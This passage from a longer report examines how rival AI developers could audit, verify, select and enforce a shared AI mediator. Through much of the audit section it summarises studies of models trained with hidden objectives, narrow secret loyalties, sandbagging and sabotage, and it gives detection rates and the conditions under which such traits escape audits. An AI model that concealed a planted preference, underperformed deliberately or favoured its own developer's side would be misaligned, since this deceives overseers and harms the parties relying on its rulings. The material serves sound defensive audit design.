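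Reuters also reports a concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The two sides in a joint audit can avoid this by choosing and paying the auditor together. If the auditor already works for one of them, the other has reason to object. If it works for both, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI, its interests are balanced, though it would still risk losing a client by failing that client's model. The contract should also specify who pays if the auditor misses something.

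### What auditors find and miss

The best evidence on hidden preferences comes from exercises in which researchers plant one in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever its trainers' scoring models would rate highly, even when those ratings were mistaken, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not.

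Four teams are too few to give a success rate, so Anthropic repeated the exercise with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent working alone found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Success depended on a tool for searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

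*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of planted behaviours and gives mixed evidence on how much access to the weights helps auditors. It tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and allowed an agent up to ten guesses about each model. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that inspect the weights did worse than this one.

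One of the 14 behaviours is close to what two sides would fear in a mediator. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to conversation rarely noticed. When another tool made the model write the user's half of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Tools that inspect the weights didn't help. On the models hardest to audit, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and then strongly trained not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent and no tool helped much. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger auditor might do better.

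A preference is hardest to find when it shows only in rare situations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen model to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of such conversations and at most once in 40 otherwise. Auditors who could only query the models and didn't know which politician the models favoured never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what triggered it.

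Auditors did better when they knew the beneficiary. The most successful technique then exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and in 10 to 13 per cent on the other two. Lamerton and Roger call these rates low, but they are encouraging for a joint audit, because the two sides already know who the likely beneficiaries are and no false alarms on the untrained models remained after a person had checked the transcripts. If one attempt in ten exposes the behaviour, an auditor will probably see it within 30 attempts. But when the researchers mixed the harmful examples into much more ordinary training data, the rate fell to 3 per cent or zero.

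Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training set, rated how concerning they were, and identified harmful examples even where they made up only about 3 per cent of the data. It became less precise as the share fell. A 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one harmful example takes about 3 ÷ *f* random conversations, where *f* is the harmful share, or about 100 conversations at 3 per cent. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a trigger during a model's initial training. If those 250 were among 10 million documents, an auditor would have to read about 120,000 for the same chance of finding one. It is safer to have a cheap model read all the records of the later training stages, which are much smaller, and to search the rest of the training data for the names of the sides.

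| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run the crossed test, question the model, try to provoke favouritism | A preference with a rare trigger |
| Weights too | Read exact probabilities, inspect internal computations, retrain a copy | The meaning of much of what it sees |
| Training records too | Search for examples that would teach a preference | Records that the developer leaves out |

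The auditor should ask for training records whenever one of the sides developed the candidate model. If the developer refuses, the other side should accept the model only when the stakes are small. A developer can also hand over incomplete records, which is one reason to have the auditor present during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that tests on the final version couldn't have caught safety incidents that arose earlier in development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it gains if companies agree.

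Auditors can also accuse innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability. After 160 person-hours on five models, the auditors had classified only one correctly. They missed one underperforming model and accused all three innocent ones, partly because the opposing team had given the innocent models odd habits to confuse the auditors. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had two right, which is still worse than guessing.

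Removing the fault was easier than finding it. Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full ability of every model that had been underperforming. Two sides with an open-weight mediator could similarly train it on a few rulings that both consider right, then repeat the crossed test. Nobody has shown that this removes favouritism. Earlier research that Lamerton and Roger cite found that planted behaviours can survive safety training, and that some training hides them instead of removing them.

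No audit can prove that a hidden preference is absent. Suppose one side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the candidate has one, and suppose the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would find the preference 58 per cent of the time, the best average in *AuditBench*, a clean report lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent. If the auditor would find it 22 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

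### Secret cases and pass marks

Each side can use secret cases to test for the bias it fears most. Suppose a model always rules for A when a claim exceeds 10,000 dollars, and only one case in 100 is that large. In a crossed test on 345 ordinary cases, this bias adds half a percentage point to A's win rate, much less than the 5 points such a test can detect. But if B suspects large claims and submits ten evenly balanced ones, a neutral model would rule for A in all ten only about one time in 1,000. B should therefore concentrate its cases where A would gain most from cheating.

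Each side can seal its cases by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. After the developer has frozen the model, both sides hand their cases to the auditor, which checks them against the hashes. Each side will pick cases that suit it, so the auditor should have each side's agents argue both roles, as in the crossed test. Swapping the beneficiary also helped Lamerton and Roger. When they named the politician whom their 7-billion-parameter model favoured, the model showed the loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 8 per cent when they named four other politicians.

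The acceptance condition sets the main pass mark, which is the largest tilt that both sides can tolerate. The two sides should set separate marks for accuracy on cases whose outcome both accept, for how often a ruling changes when the files swap places, and for the largest tilt in any important category of case. They should also limit the number of attempts. If a biased model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a developer that submits ten slightly different versions has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

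The auditor also needs a pass mark. In the British exercise, the auditors had to assign a probability of guilt of at least 90 per cent to every guilty model and no more than 50 per cent to each innocent one, and had to give a referee understandable evidence for each accusation. Two sides can do the same by giving the auditor several altered copies of a model, some with a planted preference and some without. If the auditor can't tell them apart, its clean report on the real candidate is weak evidence.

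A person should also read the most lopsided rulings, because averages can hide evidence. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without teaching them to hide it. A researcher identified all three, and cleared two innocent models, in under two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one. It flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but that evidence was lost when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts.

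A mathematical bound can serve as a pass mark for changes that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit the probability *δ* that such a change moves a judge's score by more than a tolerance *τ*. They measure the typical size of the change, Δ (a root mean square), and then add random noise to the scores. Their method works only if

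*τ* > Δ × √(2 ÷ *δ*).

If the mediator awards a share of a claim, and the sides want no more than 5 per cent of irrelevant changes to move the award by over 10 points, Δ has to be below about 1.6 points. If formatting typically moves awards by 5 points, the method first has to shrink each award's distance from 50 per cent to less than a third of what it was. An award of 90 per cent becomes about 63 per cent, which is a poor result for a side with a strong case. The guarantee also covers only the cases and kinds of change that the auditor tested, so it does not rule out a preference that nobody thought to test for.

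### What the auditor publishes and when the audit lapses

According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then settled on three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the other two don't, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which they may challenge in public as long as they don't reveal the withheld text.

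The rules of the upper tiers suit a joint audit. The auditor should publish the tests, the pass marks, the measured tilt with its margin of error, and a list of what it asked to see and didn't get. Neither side should be able to veto the result. The secret cases should not be published until the audit expires, because both sides could use them to prepare.

An audit goes out of date even if the model doesn't change. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls it a "compliance fiction" that a system stays compliant once it has passed a test, since users will bring requests that nobody anticipated. She proposes a cycle in which a model passes tests, a person approves it for use, and the operator quarantines it if its behaviour drifts. A mediator's audit could lapse after a year, or earlier if human arbitrators reverse more than an agreed share of the mediator's rulings, the sides bring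 a new type of case, or someone discovers an undeclared tie between the mediator's developer and one side.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the most useful test, measuring the gamma rays it emits, would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The country that owns the warhead can't let the inspector use a device that might record those secrets, and the inspector can't trust one that the owner built and might have rigged.

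Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. Their engineers jointly designed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement inside a closed box and shows only a green or a red light. The owner can check the design for leaks, and the inspector can check that a green light means what it should. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the state with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector, reversing their real positions. Developers could also switch roles, with each one's staff first auditing a model as the suspicious side and then defending one as its maker.

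A joint audit can use the same kind of barrier. The developer runs its confidential training records through a program that both sides have read, inside a sealed system. The system releases only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether any training example mentions either side by name. This would avoid part of the dispute over trade secrets, as long as the records are complete.

Arms-control researchers also suggest building several identical devices and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose one side builds ten machines to host the mediator, the other opens three at random, and the sides then use one of the other seven, also chosen at random. The builder's best strategy is to rig two machines, and the chance that the inspection misses both and the sides then use one of them is only about 13 per cent. This method works against tampered hardware and software,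 but not against a preference in the model's weights, because every machine holds the same weights.

### Proving what the host runs

The simplest proof of identity is a fingerprint, a hash of the weights file. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and the chance of an accidental match is negligible. At 2 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for one processor core, hashing the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes about 23 minutes. The sides also need fingerprints of the mediator's instructions, its settings and the software that runs it. Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but not which file the host used for a particular case.

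If the auditor has its own copy of the model, it can rerun a case and compare the results. This requires the same input to produce exactly the same output, which often doesn't happen with language models even when the temperature is zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, mainly because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with demand. After he rewrote the relevant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a comparable job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

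The auditor doesn't need to replay every case. If the host swaps the model in a share *s* of cases, and the auditor replays a random share *r*, the chance of catching at least one swap in *n* cases is

1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)^*n*,

assuming that a swapped model always gives a different text. Replaying 5 per cent of cases would catch a host that swaps in 10 per cent of them with 95 per cent probability after about 600 cases. A host that swaps only in a few large cases could escape, so the auditor should replay every large one. It should do this itself and not hand the files to a side, because they contain the other side's secrets.

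Secure hardware can identify the model while it runs. The chip keeps the model and the case file in protected memory, where the host can't read them, and signs a statement, called an attestation, that lists the fingerprints of what it loaded. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips by the company Phala Network found that this protection slowed most language-model requests by less than 7 per cent, and large models hardly at all. However, the attestation can be trusted only while the chip's signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors in an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost under 1,000 dollars. The attack required physical access to the machine, so neither side should host the mediator, even on secure hardware.

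When the model is closed and its developer offers no attestation, the sides can at least test for a swap. They save many answers to fixed prompts during the audit, collect new ones later, and check whether both sets could come from the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin detected altered models a median of 77.4 per cent of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A test of this kind would probably miss a narrow change, since the loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built behaved almost exactly like the originals in ordinary conversation.

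A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the host or the chip. The developer commits to a fingerprint of its secret weights, then supplies a proof with each ruling that those weights produced the ruling. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *zkLLM* (2024) reported a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a proof for K3 would take more than two days, and a ruling with long reasoning would take far longer. The method is too slow for mediators of that size, though it might suit a small one in a large dispute.

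| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Minutes per file | Doesn't show which file the host used |
| Replaying cases | About 60% more time per run, plus the replays | Needs a second copy of the model |
| Secure hardware | Under 7% more time for most requests | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Statistical test | About ten answers per prompt | Missed about a quarter of alterations, and probably most narrow ones |
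| Cryptographic proof | Up to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model | Too slow for large models |

For an open-weight mediator, the sides can afford to combine a fingerprint, a neutral host with secure hardware, and replays of a random sample. Together these would add less than a dollar a case, even if the whole 1-dollar fee in the earlier examples paid for computing. For a closed model, the sides should insist on attestation, because the statistical test can't rule out the narrow changes that matter most.

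### When the model changes

When a new version comes out, the audited one keeps ruling until the new one has passed the same audit with fresh secret cases and both sides have agreed to it in writing. Each case stays with the version in use when it was filed. A new version needs its own audit because results can shift between versions, as they did between two Claude versions on the Lemon disputes.

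A change is anything that alters a fingerprint, including a new instruction, a different reasoning setting or a more compressed copy. Minor software updates don't need a full audit if the auditor can show that they make no difference. If the auditor replays 500 old cases and every ruling is identical, the sides can be 95 per cent confident that the update alters fewer than 0.6 per cent of rulings. If any ruling differs, the update needs a full retest. If the change fixes an urgent security flaw, the sides should suspend the mediator and use their fallback until the retest is complete.

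Retesting is expensive enough to discourage frequent updates. The British exercise took 240 person-hours for five models. If a joint audit took as many, it would cost 36,000 dollars at an invented rate of 150 dollars an hour. In the earlier example the two sides together save 28 dollars a case, so they would need about 1,300 cases to recover the cost of each audit. A pair of companies with 2,000 disputes a year could recover the cost of auditing one new version a year but not two. A closed model's developer may want to retire old versions faster than that, so before paying for the audit, the two sides should get the developer's promise to keep the audited version running.

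## Agreeing on a candidate: vetoes, shortlists and votes

Two developers can test the same candidates, agree on every result and still want different mediators. Employers and unions have the same problem when they need one arbitrator, and economists have studied the procedures that arbitration agencies offer them. Rival developers have no similar record of choosing mediators, so the evidence in this section comes from human arbitration, experiments with students, simulations and theory.

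Suppose developers A and B have five candidates: A's own model (*a*), B's own model (*b*), a closed model from an outside developer (*c*), an open-weight model (*d*) and a panel (*e*). Both think the open-weight model is too weak for their cases. A prefers the closed outside model to the panel, because B's model sits on the panel. B prefers the panel, because it competes with the developer of the outside model. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

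- A: *a*, *c*, *e*, *d*, *b*
- B: *b*, *e*, *c*, *d*, *a*

### Striking and ranking

Many arbitration agencies use a procedure called veto-rank. Both sides receive the same list, which has an odd number of names. Each side secretly strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest, so with five names it strikes two and ranks three. The agency appoints the arbitrator with the best combined rank among the names that neither side struck, and breaks ties by lot.

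De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), judge such procedures by two tests. An outcome is efficient if no other candidate is better for both sides. It meets the minimum-satisfaction test if each side ranks at least half of the other candidates below it. With five candidates, that means the winner is in each side's top three. At least one candidate always passes, because two sets of three drawn from five must overlap.

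If each side prefers at least three candidates to its fallback, both sides will accept any outcome that passes the minimum-satisfaction test, so the outcome also meets the acceptance condition. The sides should check that they each have three such candidates before they start, because otherwise they could waste time on a procedure that picks a mediator one side would refuse.

In the example, *c* and *e* pass both tests. If both sides are honest, A strikes *b* and *d*, B strikes *a* and *d*, and *c* and *e* tie. But A can do better by leaving *d*, which both sides dislike, for B to strike and using its own second strike on *e*. B can likewise leave *d* to A and strike *c*.

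| | B strikes *a* and *d* (honest) | B strikes *a* and *c* |
|---|---|---|
| **A strikes *b* and *d* (honest)** | *c* or *e*, by lot | *e* |
| **A strikes *b* and *e*** | *c* | *d* |

If only one side plays the trick, it is certain to get its second choice. If both do, they get *d*, which each ranks below *c* and *e*. Suppose each side values its candidates, from first choice to last, at 1 dollar, 75 cents, 50 cents, 25 cents and nothing. If the two sides choose only between these two ways of striking, there is an equilibrium in which each plays the trick one time in three, so they end up with *d* about one time in nine.

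### Why secret, simultaneous choices fail

Counting the votes differently wouldn't fix this. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which both sides move at once can guarantee, for all possible rankings, that every equilibrium outcome passes both tests.

Without lotteries, this follows from an older theorem. If a simultaneous procedure always has an equilibrium and all its equilibria are efficient, it must always give the same side its first choice. When the two sides rank the candidates in exactly opposite order, that is the other side's last choice, so the procedure fails the minimum-satisfaction test.

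Lotteries don't help either. When two rankings are exact opposites, only the middle candidate is in both top threes, so the procedure must pick it for certain. Suppose that candidate is *c* and both sides then come to like it more relative to every other candidate. Neither side has a new reason to change its move, so the moves that produced *c* are still an equilibrium. The same argument works for *e*, starting from a different pair of opposite rankings. De Clippel and colleagues choose the two starting points so that both arguments end at the same pair of rankings, in which one side puts *c* first and *e* second and the other side does the reverse. The procedure would then have to pick both *c* and *e* for certain, which is impossible.

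This result doesn't apply to procedures in which the sides take turns, but De Clippel and colleagues also prove that no procedure of either kind can guarantee the outcomes that veto-rank would give honest players.

### Shortlisting

Their alternative is shortlisting. One side names three of the five candidates, and the other picks one of the three.

If A moves first, its favourite among B's top three (*b*, *e* and *c*) is *c*, so it names *c* and the two candidates B likes least, *d* and *a*, and B picks *c*. If B moves first, its favourite among A's top three is *e*, so it names *e*, *d* and *b*, and A picks *e*. Both outcomes pass both tests. Here, moving first gets each side a candidate one place higher in its own ranking, so the sides should toss a coin to decide who goes first.

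De Clippel and colleagues show that no other rule with only two moves, both made in the open, always leads to outcomes that pass both tests. Longer procedures can also work but require more foresight. Under alternate strikes, which some arbitration cases already use, the sides take turns removing a name until one is left. If A goes first in the example, it can still get *c*, but only by striking *e*, its own third choice, first. If it starts with the obvious strike against *b* and B plays well, it gets *e*. A has to think through all four strikes to see this.

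Whoever writes the list can influence the result under any of these procedures. Suppose B adds two more versions of its own model to the list and ranks them just below *b*, while A ranks them last. The list now has seven candidates, so the first mover names four. B's top four are its three models and *e*. The outcome is *e* whoever moves first, so A has lost its chance of getting *c*. Companies release new versions every few months, so this would be easy. The sides can prevent it by allowing each developer only one model on the list.

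### The laboratory test

De Clippel and colleagues compared the procedures in an experiment with 158 students at New York University, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. The five options were worth between nothing and 1 dollar to each player, in the same steps as above. Everyone played 40 rounds with changing partners, ten for each of four pairs of rankings, and knew both their own and their partner's rankings.

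Under veto-rank, at most half of the players were honest for any pair of rankings, and for one pair only 26 per cent were. Many of the others chose strategically. When the sides disagreed only about which of two options was better, 69 per cent of the dishonest players made a choice that would have been best against an honest opponent. The table gives the share of outcomes that failed each test.

| How the two rankings compare | Minimum satisfaction, veto-rank | Minimum satisfaction, shortlisting | Efficiency, veto-rank | Efficiency, shortlisting |
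|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact opposites | 27% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Opposed on the top two only | 3% | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on first and third, same second choice | 12% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Mixed, with one side's favourite the other's last choice | 21% | 10% | 19% | 7% |

Shortlisting did better with all four pairs of rankings, though the difference in the third row could easily be chance. In the three cases where the players had something to gain jointly, their combined monetary payoff was only 2 to 3 per cent higher under shortlisting. Two developers should therefore put more effort into getting good candidates onto the list than into choosing the procedure.

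The comparison between veto-rank and shortlisting changed as players gained experience. When the rankings were exact opposites, veto-rank's failure rate on the minimum-satisfaction test was 41 per cent for players who met this pair of rankings early in the session and 11 per cent for those who met it late. Shortlisting's failure rate fell less, from 21 to 13 per cent, so experienced players did about equally well with either procedure. With the mixed rankings, veto-rank's failure rate rose slightly with experience, from 19 to 24 per cent, while shortlisting's fell from 16 to 6. Companies will have lawyers who know the procedure, so shortlisting should help them mainly when their rankings partly agree.

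The two sides will probably partly agree, since both want a competent mediator at a reasonable price. De Clippel and colleagues checked this for human arbitrators, using records from New Jersey, where unions and public employers chose arbitrators by veto-rank between 1985 and 1996. The names the two sides struck overlapped significantly, which wouldn't have happened if they had wanted opposite things.

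The third row shows a weakness of shortlisting. Even when both players had the same second choice, a first mover could get its own favourite by listing it with two bad options. Some second movers responded by picking one of the bad options, although this cost them money too. They rarely did this in the second row, where no compromise was available. Perhaps because they expected this response, 42 per cent of first movers with a shared second choice put it on the shortlist. A developer that moves first might also shortlist a compromise if it will deal with the other company again.

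### Guessing the other side's ranking

The players in the experiment could see each other's rankings. De Clippel and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the parties in real arbitration know each other's rankings too, because unions and employers deal with each other for years and the agency sends both the same information about each candidate. Rival developers can guess part of each other's rankings, since each will put its own model first and its rival's last. The order of the other three is harder to guess, because it depends on tests that each side may have run in private.

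A wrong guess about the other side's preferences can leave both sides worse off. Suppose B's tests have convinced it that *d* is better than *c*, and A doesn't know. A moves first and names *a*, *c* and *d*, expecting B to pick *c*. B picks *d*, although both sides would have preferred *e*. With the values above, A expects to gain from this shortlist as long as it thinks the chance of B picking *d* is below one half, so a well-reasoned shortlist could still end in *d* fairly often.

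A can instead safely name its own top three, *a*, *c* and *e*, and B then picks *e*. A doesn't need to know B's ranking to do this, and the result always passes both tests. It is in A's top three because A named it, and in B's because the shortlist included at least one of B's top three. Anything A likes better was also on the shortlist, and B passed it over. A gives up the advantage of moving first, but this is worthwhile when the sides know little about each other.

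The second mover, B, also has a reason to mislead A. If B can convince A that it ranks *c* fourth, perhaps by complaining about the outside developer's conflicts of interest, A will expect B to reject *c* and will aim for *e*, which B prefers to *c*. A should therefore trust B's objections to a candidate only if B has published test results that support them.

Unpublished 1986 work by David Bloom and Christopher Cavanagh, cited by De Clippel and colleagues, shows that honest play under veto-rank is an equilibrium if each side thinks every possible ranking by the other is equally likely. Neither A nor B could think that, because each knows which model its rival will put first.

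The New Jersey records suggest that parties don't always report their true rankings. In 249 instances, an employer had the same two arbitrators to rank in two cases, and neither had been chosen in any case in between. An honest employer should have ranked them the same way both times, but the order changed in about a third of the instances. Some of those changes may have been honest, for instance because the second case raised different issues. But if even a few were tactical, an agency that treats past rankings as sincere will misjudge what the parties want.

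### What a proposal gives away

When a side proposes a mediator after a dispute has started, its choice can reveal what it thinks of its own case. The economist Jin Yeub Kim has studied how parties who already hold private information choose a third party.

Suppose A claims 2,000 dollars from B, and A's logs are either strong or weak. B thinks the two are equally likely. An accurate mediator would rule for A 95 per cent of the time if the logs are strong and 5 per cent if they are weak. A careless mediator would do so 70 and 30 per cent of the time. The expected award is then:

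| | Accurate mediator | Careless mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong logs** | 1,900 dollars | 1,400 dollars |
| **Weak logs** | 100 dollars | 600 dollars |

With weak logs, A would rather have the careless mediator. But if only claimants with weak logs propose it, B can infer that A's logs are weak and will offer no more than about 600 dollars to settle. If A proposes the accurate mediator, as a claimant with strong logs would, B can't tell whether A's logs are strong or weak and might settle for about 1,000 dollars, the average of 1,900 and 100. A may therefore propose the accurate mediator in the hope of settling before it is used. If B refuses to settle, A expects only 100 dollars.

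Strikes and proposals also reveal information. If A strikes a model that looked neutral in public tests, B may infer that A's private tests went badly. If A proposes a particular open-weight model, B may suspect that A has already practiced its arguments on a copy.

A host that both sides trust could keep the rankings secret by collecting them, working out what shortlisting would produce and announcing only the winner. But the sides would then be moving at the same time again, and both would be tempted to lie. B would gain by reporting *d* above *c*, because that would take *c* out of its top three. A would gain by reporting *d* above *e*. If both did so, the host would announce *d*, whichever side it treated as the first mover. The sides therefore have to choose between hiding their rankings and using a procedure that rewards honesty. They lose least by choosing a mediator before a dispute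 arises, when their rankings don't yet reveal anything about a case.

### Agents that vote on a mediator

In simulations, AI agents have also chosen mediators by voting. In *CoopEval*, the test in which six models played four dilemmas, each agent proposed a plan for a mediator, and then each could vote for any number of the plans. The plan with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Tewolde and colleagues used a vote because agents choosing freely among several similar plans might have failed to settle on the same one.

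In three of the four games, the agents unanimously approved at least one plan 70 to 90 per cent of the time. They agreed less often in the fourth, where three players had to pay for a shared resource. The plans were also mostly sound. In the two simpler games, delegating to a proposed plan was an equilibrium 80 to 89 per cent of the time, and the rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two. GPT-4o wrote weak plans in both of those harder games, and Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2 each did so in one. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that one good proposal is often enough, so an agent on a weaker model can benefit from a plan that a stronger model wrote.

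These agents had little reason to disagree, because a plan that makes everyone cooperate is good for all of them. The vote works less well when each side has a favourite. In the example with five candidates, two honest sides would each approve their top three, and *c* and *e* would tie. A can make *c* win outright by withdrawing its approval of *e*. B can reply by withdrawing its approval of *c*, which leaves *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* with one approval each, and the lot decides among the four. With the values above, this is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its vote alone. Half the time, one side's own model becomes the mediator. Approval voting is therefore a poor way for two rivals to choose between real models, although it worked well for plans.

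Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had agents vote in a more realistic setting. Eighteen agents, each able to produce only one of three goods, traded for 200 rounds, and either partner in a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. At the start, the agents proposed and voted on rules for what a mediator would do when both partners delegated to it and when only one did. The options included completing the trade as agreed and cancelling it. The winning rules applied for the whole session, but agents decided trade by trade whether to use the mediator.

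The agents used the mediator for 57.8 per cent of trades. Honest agents earned a total of 1,556 units with it, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other. The total with the mediator was the highest of the eight conditions, even though the experimenters kept adding agents that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 in the market. Ng and Shen then wrote six versions of a more cunning attacker. The most damaging one cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent by spreading rumours about their intentions and flooding them with false offers.

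All the honest agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, so none of them had to accept a mediator from a rival's developer. The cheaters arrived in round 51, after the vote, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could get bad rules adopted. Ng and Shen also ran each condition only once. The result still supports choosing a mediator once instead of negotiating over every deal. When agents could sign binding contracts, each contract needed a proposal, a review and two signatures. Of 4,817 contracts, the other party rejected 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. The agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 8,330 under mediation, and honest agents earned less than they did with no mechanism.

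In both simulations, the agents voted on written rules. If companies let their agents vote on which model should mediate, the agents' preference for models from their own family could influence the vote, as it influenced the grading of answers. The companies should choose the mediator themselves, or at least set the ranking their agents submit.

### Choosing before or after a dispute

Once a dispute has started, one side may gain by rejecting every mediator. Suppose A has a claim that it would win nine times in ten, and human arbitration costs each side 15 dollars, as in the earlier example. Without a mediator, A would drop the claim if it were worth less than about 17 dollars, because arbitration would cost more than A could expect to win. B knows this, so it has a strong reason to reject each mediator that A suggests. Before any dispute, B doesn't know whether it will owe money or be owed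 it, so it has a reason to agree. Choosing a mediator then also keeps the sides' proposals from revealing anything about a case.

If the sides wait until a dispute arises to choose a mediator, they know what kind of case they have. They can pick a stronger model for a long technical record and use the latest audited version. Neither side will have had months to rehearse against the chosen model. For a rare and expensive dispute, such as a security breach, these advantages may outweigh the risk of stalling.

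Companies whose agents meet as strangers cannot choose a mediator together beforehand. Two proposals try to solve this with a pool of mediators that each company accepts separately. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They expire after six months, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard. Each author works for a company with an interest in the result.

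Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes that each principal sign an "arbitration mandate" when it deploys an agent. The mandate names the pool, the governing law and the fees. A principal can replace its mandate later, but transactions already under way keep the old one. Panels of AI arbitrators decide disputes worth up to 1,000 dollars by three votes out of five, and human arbitrators handle larger ones. A verifiable random function, rather than either side, picks the panel. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the result, but anyone can check it afterwards.

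The draw depends on the text of the filing, so a claimant colluding with the holder of the secret key could reword its filing until it got a panel it liked. The two-number draw described for rotation avoids this because both sides contribute to the result. Stone's company, SwarmSync, would choose the members of the arbitrator pool, and Stone lists capture of the pool by one operator as a remaining risk. An operator that controlled 8 of 20 arbitrators would have a majority on about 30 per cent of randomly drawn panels of five, and one that controlled 4 of 20 would have a majority on about 3 per cent.

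Stone recommends a pool with models from different providers and regular checks for pairs of arbitrators that rule the same way. This reduces the risk of capture but leaves the two sides' own models in the pool. Developers who use such a pool should insist that the draw exclude models from either side's model families.

Under the draft *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a dispute service would publish a register of human and AI arbitrators, with their qualifications, availability and the results of any bias audit. The protocol doesn't prescribe a way to choose among them, but recommends considering cost, past performance and, where the rules allow, the parties' preferences. The parties could challenge an appointment on grounds of bias. That version of the draft expired in April 2026. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs the first service built on the protocol.

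The right to challenge resembles a veto, but veto-rank allows each side only a fixed number of strikes. A side that can challenge every appointment can stall indefinitely, so two developers should agree on a limit. They would also need better information than the register would give them. In the draft's sample entry for an arbitrator based on GPT-4, the audit covers bias by gender, organisation size and claim size, but not whether the model favours agents built on OpenAI's models, which a rival developer would ask about first.

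A random draw from a pool reveals nothing about either side's ranking, and neither side can manipulate it by lying. But the result doesn't depend on what the sides want. If A and B drew from *c*, *d* and *e*, they would get *d* a third of the time, although both rank it last of the three.

Two developers whose agents meet often can combine the methods. At deployment they run shortlisting twice, once with each side moving first, which gives them a pool of *c* and *e*. After each filing they draw one at random. On average, each side does as well as it would if they tossed a coin once for the first move. A side that wants to rehearse has to prepare for both mediators. If the developer of *c* withdraws it or replaces it with an unaudited version, *e* can rule alone until the sides rerun the procedure.

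## Keeping both sides, and the mediator's owner, to the agreement

After two developers have chosen a mediator, either can refuse a ruling that goes against it, or train its agents to write arguments that exploit the mediator's biases instead of making better cases. The company that owns or runs the mediator can bias it or exploit what it learns from the files. These forms of defection need different remedies because some, like a missed payment, are obvious to both sides, while others, like a slight bias, can stay hidden for years.

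### Why a loser would pay

A side that loses a case can pay, or it can keep the money and lose the mediator. Let *L* be the loss, *D* the deposit that the side forfeits if it refuses, and *v* what it expects to save on the next mediated case. The weight *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much the next case counts compared with the present one. It falls if the next case is far off or may never come. All future cases together are worth *v* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), so the side pays if

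*L* ≤ *D* + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) × *v*.

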